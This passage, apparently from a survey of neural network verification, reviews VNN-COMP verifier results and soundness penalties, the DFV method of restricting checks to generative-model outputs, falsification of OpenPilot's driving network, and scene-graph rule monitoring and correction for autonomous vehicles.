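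The low score on ViT, the vision transformer benchmark, has more to do with the network's operations, because its attention mechanism involves nonlinear functions other than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had already cut the models to two or three layers. It also removed the problems that a simple method could prove, so the score understates how well verifiers do on such models in general.

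When a verifier doesn't support an operation, this looks like poor performance in the overall ranking. Bright, a new tool for fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, entered 11 of the 24 benchmarks. It solved 85% of the problems in those 11, but only 61% of the problems in the whole track. Several of the benchmarks it skipped use operations it doesn't support.

Properties of the same type can also differ greatly in difficulty. For a new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. About 5% timed out. On one classifier, 14% timed out, compared with 7% on a narrower network trained for the same task and the same size of image change. Kaulen deliberately included many hard problems in the 60 chosen for the competition, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

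ReluSplitter, the tool behind the 2025 paper on destabilizing neurons, separates structure from function more cleanly than GDVB, which has to retrain each network. ReluSplitter rewrites a network without changing the function it computes. A simple identity shows how this is possible. Suppose a neuron's value z always lies between 1 and 3, so that the neuron is stable. Then

z = 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z),

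and the right-hand side has two neurons that can each be on or off. In 2026 α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems in the ReluSplitter benchmark, which includes both original and rewritten networks. PyRAT solved 94 and NNV, in fifth place overall, 57. The benchmark still distinguishes most verifiers, but no longer the best two.

These results weaken one argument for running many verifiers. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the top verifiers complemented each other. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other did not. In 2026, however, another tool solved more problems than α,β-CROWN on only two of the 24 regular benchmarks. Totals can hide differences on individual problems, so a second verifier may still help. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and Xu and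 colleagues worried about this kind of selection. But the team seems to have chosen hard problems rather than ones that favored its tool, since those seven benchmarks contain 147 of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN failed to solve.

### Errors in the verifiers themselves

A bug in a verifier can lead it to report a false proof, and for most benchmark problems nobody knows the right answer in advance. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. When tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If no tool finds the violation, a tool that reports a false proof still earns full points.

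Ladner and colleagues count 94 penalties for NeuralSAT (which Dwyer helped develop), 58 for nnenum and 1 for α,β-CROWN. These include penalties for missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers, so a penalty doesn't necessarily mean a false proof. Vibecheck had no penalties, although its developers had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months.

The ViT results show how little this system can establish about some proofs. ACT, which came tenth in the regular track, reported proofs for all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-100 it proved only 35, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. No tool found a counterexample to any of the ViT proofs, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most properties that an attack could falsify, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have an unusually good method for transformers, but the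 competition can't confirm it.

One remedy is to build problems with known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes logic puzzles as networks, so that a violation exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Four tools got all 100 right. SoundnessBench plants counterexamples that are hard for attacks to find. SuperSimple's PGD attack found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. The α,β-CROWN team also designed this benchmark, and their tool received its only regular-track penalty on it.

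*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) instead constructs problems in which the property provably holds. These exposed several numerical tolerance issues and a programming error in popular verifiers. The paper also measures different sources of difficulty in each problem. Tests of five leading verifiers found that different problems strain different parts of the verification process.

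Testing a verifier on problems with known answers can reveal faults, but it can't confirm the verifier's result on a new network. The VNN-COMP organizers eventually want to require that whenever a verifier claims a property holds, it also supplies a proof that a separate program can check.

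## Restricting the search to realistic inputs

A counterexample can be correct but of little use. The DroNet properties cover every possible image, and PGD's counterexamples to them looked like random noise. A drone's camera would not produce such images, so retraining the network to remove these violations might not make the drone any safer.

Toledo and colleagues regard a network's behavior as undefined on inputs unlike its training data, so they want to check a property only on realistic inputs. Since no formula can define these inputs, their method, DFV, learns an approximation of them from data.

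### How DFV works

DFV uses a generative model, a network that produces new examples resembling its training data. In most of the experiments, the model is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which pairs an encoder network that compresses each image into a short list of "latent" numbers with a decoder network that rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes the latent numbers towards a standard Gaussian distribution, so the decoder can turn random numbers drawn from that distribution into new images.

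DFV discards the encoder and places the decoder M in front of the network N. For a property that restricts only the outputs, the new problem is

for all z in [−c, c]^d: φ_Y(N(M(z))),

where z is a list of d latent numbers and c limits how far each can be from 0. If the property also has a precondition on the image, DFV applies it to M(z). The construction resembles DNNF's prefix, except that training determines what the added layers compute. The result is an ordinary correctness problem, which existing falsifiers and verifiers can take as input.

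Without DFV, an attack on DroNet can change 40,000 pixels independently. With DFV, it can change only 512 latent numbers, and the decoder turns each change into a coordinated change across the image. If the attack finds a latent vector z that violates the property, the counterexample is the image M(z).

### The clothing experiment

The first experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale pictures of clothes. Its 20 properties follow the pattern of the GHPR digit problems. One requires that whenever the network classifies a picture as a sneaker, the sneaker score is closer to the sandal score than to the shirt score. Toledo and colleagues ran four attacks and three verifiers five times on each property, with and without DFV, for 100 runs per tool in each condition. Each run had an hour. The appendix by Toledo and colleagues gives the number of runs that found a violation:

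| Tool | Without DFV | With DFV |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85 | 71 |
| DeepFool | 74 | 56 |
| BIM | 73 | 53 |
| FGSM | 71 | 48 |
| nnenum (verifier) | 61 | 64 |
| Neurify (verifier) | 59 | 7 |
| VeriNet (verifier) | 49 | 2 |

To measure realism, the team trained a second, larger VAE on the same data, used it to rebuild each counterexample 100 times, and averaged the similarity between the rebuilt images and the original. A score of 1 would mean identical images. The median score was under 0.1 without DFV and above 0.6 with it. The counterexamples found without DFV looked like noise, while most of those found with it bore some resemblance to boots, trousers or sandals.

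The similarity score has a bias, however. Counterexamples from DFV tended to score higher than the median for real pictures in the test set. Toledo and colleagues take this as a sign that the counterexamples come from the real distribution, but images made by one autoencoder are probably also easy for another to reconstruct. The score separates clothing from noise well but is much less informative about whether a picture could be a real photograph. The team planned studies in which people would judge the images.

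The drop in violations also has more than one cause. Some violations disappeared because they existed only among unrealistic images. But Neurify timed out in 93 runs with DFV and VeriNet timed out in 98, so their counts were low mainly because the combined network was too hard for them. On one property, the tools found violations only with DFV. The original problem already allowed every image the decoder can make, so the unrestricted searches had missed those violations.

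The paper's appendix contradicts its most promising verification result. The paper reports that nnenum proved 25 problems on the restricted space and none on the original, but the appendix lists 25 nnenum runs as "unknown" and no proofs by any tool. Even if the reported result is right, the 25 proofs could cover as few as five properties, each proved five times.

### What a proof would cover

A proof with DFV applies only to images that the decoder can produce. Toledo and colleagues say that verification requires a model that includes every feasible input, and may include others, because otherwise a real input could go unchecked. Training a VAE does not ensure that it includes every feasible input. They acknowledge that proofs will require further work to show that the generative model is faithful.

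The model in the clothing experiment was far from complete. The team gave it only 2 latent dimensions and one hidden layer of 24 neurons so that all seven tools could run. They also replaced the decoder's smooth output function with a ramp built from ReLUs, because two of the three verifiers supported only ReLUs. Two latent dimensions can describe only a two-dimensional surface in a space of 784 pixels, and most real pictures of clothes will lie off that surface. This is less of a problem for falsification than for verification, because a developer can look at each counterexample and decide whether it matters.

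The paper also states that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution. That is the probability that a single Gaussian number falls between −5 and 5. The DroNet models use 512 latent numbers, and the probability that all of them fall in that range is still about 99.97%, so the figure is nearly right for the hypercube that DFV searches. But the paper applies it to a ball of radius 5, which contains less than 10^−229 of the distribution because a typical Gaussian point in 512 dimensions is about √512 ≈ 22.6 from the center.

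The hypercube has the opposite problem, because its corners are about 113 from the center, five times as far as a typical point, and the decoder has had almost no training there. An attack can search these regions, so a counterexample from DFV may not be a typical output of the generative model. The choice of c also matters more as the dimension grows. The clothing experiment used c = 3, which covers 99.5% of a two-dimensional Gaussian but would cover only about 25% of a 512-dimensional one.

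A second experiment, which tested 90 VAE designs using only PGD, showed that the results depend heavily on these choices. For one design, increasing c from 0.25 to 1.25 raised the number of violations from 25 to 95 out of 100 runs. Decoders with more layers produced fewer but more realistic counterexamples. The paper's summary recommends fewer layers for better quality, but its data contradict this. More latent dimensions produced more varied counterexamples, including odd ones such as a sandal that seemed to be printed on a shirt.

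### DroNet with two generative models

The third experiment used the ten DroNet properties again. Toledo and colleagues omitted the verifiers, which could not handle networks of this size, and ran PGD five times per property. They compared a VAE with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

| Search space | Runs with a violation (of 50) | Properties violated (of 10) | Median time to a violation |
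|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 50 | 10 | 321 s |
| Images from the VAE | 28 | 6 | 146 s |
| Images from the GAN | 9 | 2 | 259 s |

Counterexamples from the unrestricted search scored at most 0.11 for similarity, while those from DFV scored at least 0.42. The VAE's images were blurry but had roads, trees and horizons. The GAN's images had sharper lines but fewer recognizable road features. The differences in time were not statistically significant.

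This result is the best evidence for DFV as a falsification method, because the method worked on a large network without clearly taking longer. It also shows that what counts as "realistic" depends on the generative model. The two models learned from the same images, yet one led to violations of six properties and the other to violations of two. The remaining properties may hold for realistic images, or PGD may have failed to find the violations, or the generative models may not produce the images that would reveal them.

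### Falsification on a commercial driving system

In *Finding Property Violations through Network Falsification* (2022), von Stein and Elbaum tested a network already in use on the road by applying DNNF to OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai that then supported over 150 vehicle models. They kept the images plausible with a simpler method than DFV, starting from recorded road images and allowing only small changes.

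OpenPilot's main network, supercombo, has 356 operations, compared with 74 in the largest network from the DNNF experiments. It takes four inputs, including a pair of consecutive camera images and a record of its own earlier state, and returns 6,472 numbers. DNNF assumed a single input. Von Stein and Elbaum extended it to hold the other three inputs constant while the attack changed the images. They also added support for an operation that splits data into parts. This work took about 80 hours and 300 lines of code, most of them for tests.

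They checked three properties on ten images, with ten PGD runs per image:

| What must not change much | Runs with a violation | Images with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the lane lines | 17% | 4 of 10 |
| Position of the nearest lane lines | 47% | 6 of 10 |
| Confidence in the position of cars ahead | 58% | 6 of 10 |

Nine of the ten images had at least one violation. In one, the altered picture looked grainy but was still easy for a person to read. The far end of the predicted right lane line moved 1.12 meters to the right, exceeding the limit of a quarter of a lane, or 0.925 meters. The left line also moved slightly, so the network in effect predicted a gentle right-hand bend that was not there.

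Random noise of the same size hardly changed the network's output on the ten images tested, so ordinary camera noise probably wouldn't cause these failures, even though the counterexamples look like slightly noisy photographs. A counterexample close to a real image is recognizable, but it may still be unlikely to occur. The study also examined the network by itself, so it doesn't show whether the rest of OpenPilot would have steered the car wrongly.

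The hardest remaining problem was inputs that depend on each other. In a moving car, a changed image would also change the network's record of its earlier state, but the extended tool could vary only one input at a time. Preparing the search problem took between 79 and 151 seconds on average, longer than the search itself for two of the three properties. Von Stein and Elbaum expected engineering effort, more than any technical barrier, to be the main obstacle to supporting other networks.

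### From pixels to objects

Most of what a driver or regulator cares about, such as whether a car brakes for a truck of any color, is hard to express as small pixel changes. In *Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2023) proposed properties about the things in an image. For example, an existing vision model finds the pixels that belong to a face, and a small prefix network recolors them all together. The attack controls only the color and its intensity, which have a clear meaning, unlike DFV's latent numbers.

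They tested a network that classifies faces by gender, using 8,417 photographs. Varying the skin color within a range of natural tones changed the network's answer for 437 of them (5.2%), and varying the hair color changed it for 502 (6.0%). The method inherits the errors of the vision model that finds the face or hair. These errors lead to false alarms in falsification and false guarantees in verification.

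The group then moved from altering images to describing scenes. In *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*, Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2023) represented driving scenes as graphs whose nodes are objects such as cars and lanes and whose edges are relationships such as "is in" or "is in front of". These graphs make it easy to state rules about vehicles and intersections. But the approach only detects violations as the vehicle drives, and can't prove that a rule will hold in other situations.

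Some traffic rules also require the monitor to track individual objects. Following too closely means staying too close to the same vehicle for some time, and the earlier language could not distinguish this from passing close behind two different vehicles in turn. In *Scene Flow Specifications*, Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2025) added variables that keep referring to the same object over time. The new language can express 110 of the 114 sections of Virginia's driving code that apply to autonomous vehicles, up from 87. In 30 simulated drives, three research driving systems broke such rules more than 40 times, mostly by failing to yield at intersections.

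The latest step is to correct the vehicle. Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance*, present M4PC, which builds a scene graph from the sensors, works out which rules apply, and moves the driving system's command to the nearest value those rules allow. If a stop sign is near and the system tries to accelerate, M4PC makes it brake. It needs no access to the system's internals. The team tested it on ten simulated routes, five times each, and scored how much of the route each vehicle completed, with penalties for infractions:

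| Driving system | No correction | M4PC, graph from sensors | M4PC, graph from simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 76.9 | 80.0 | 87.2 |
| Interfuser | 59.4 | 60.1 | 69.7 |
| Pylot | 69.0 | 75.4 | 80.5 |

The corrected command always satisfies the rules M4PC has activated, but M4PC can activate a rule only if it detects the situation correctly. The scores rose by about 10 points or more with perfect information from the simulator, but with sensors the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The sensor version cut TCP's stop-sign infractions from 1.10 to 0.20 per route, but hardly reduced red-light infractions in the other two systems, probably because its vision model often missed distant traffic lights. TCP's collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.10 to 0.22 per route, as the two rules in force for TCP concerned only stop signs. The vision model was also too slow for real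 roads.

In *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Elbaum discussed assurance in military systems. He called it an illusion that a human in the loop will make everything safe when decisions take seconds, and said people should instead work on the design and ensure that the system is correct before deployment. He based this on time pressure and human cognitive limits, and did not cite his verification results. Such assurance is not yet available even for cars. *Scene Flow Specifications*, which he coauthored a year later, describes current testing and verification methods as inadequate for making a safety case for autonomous systems.
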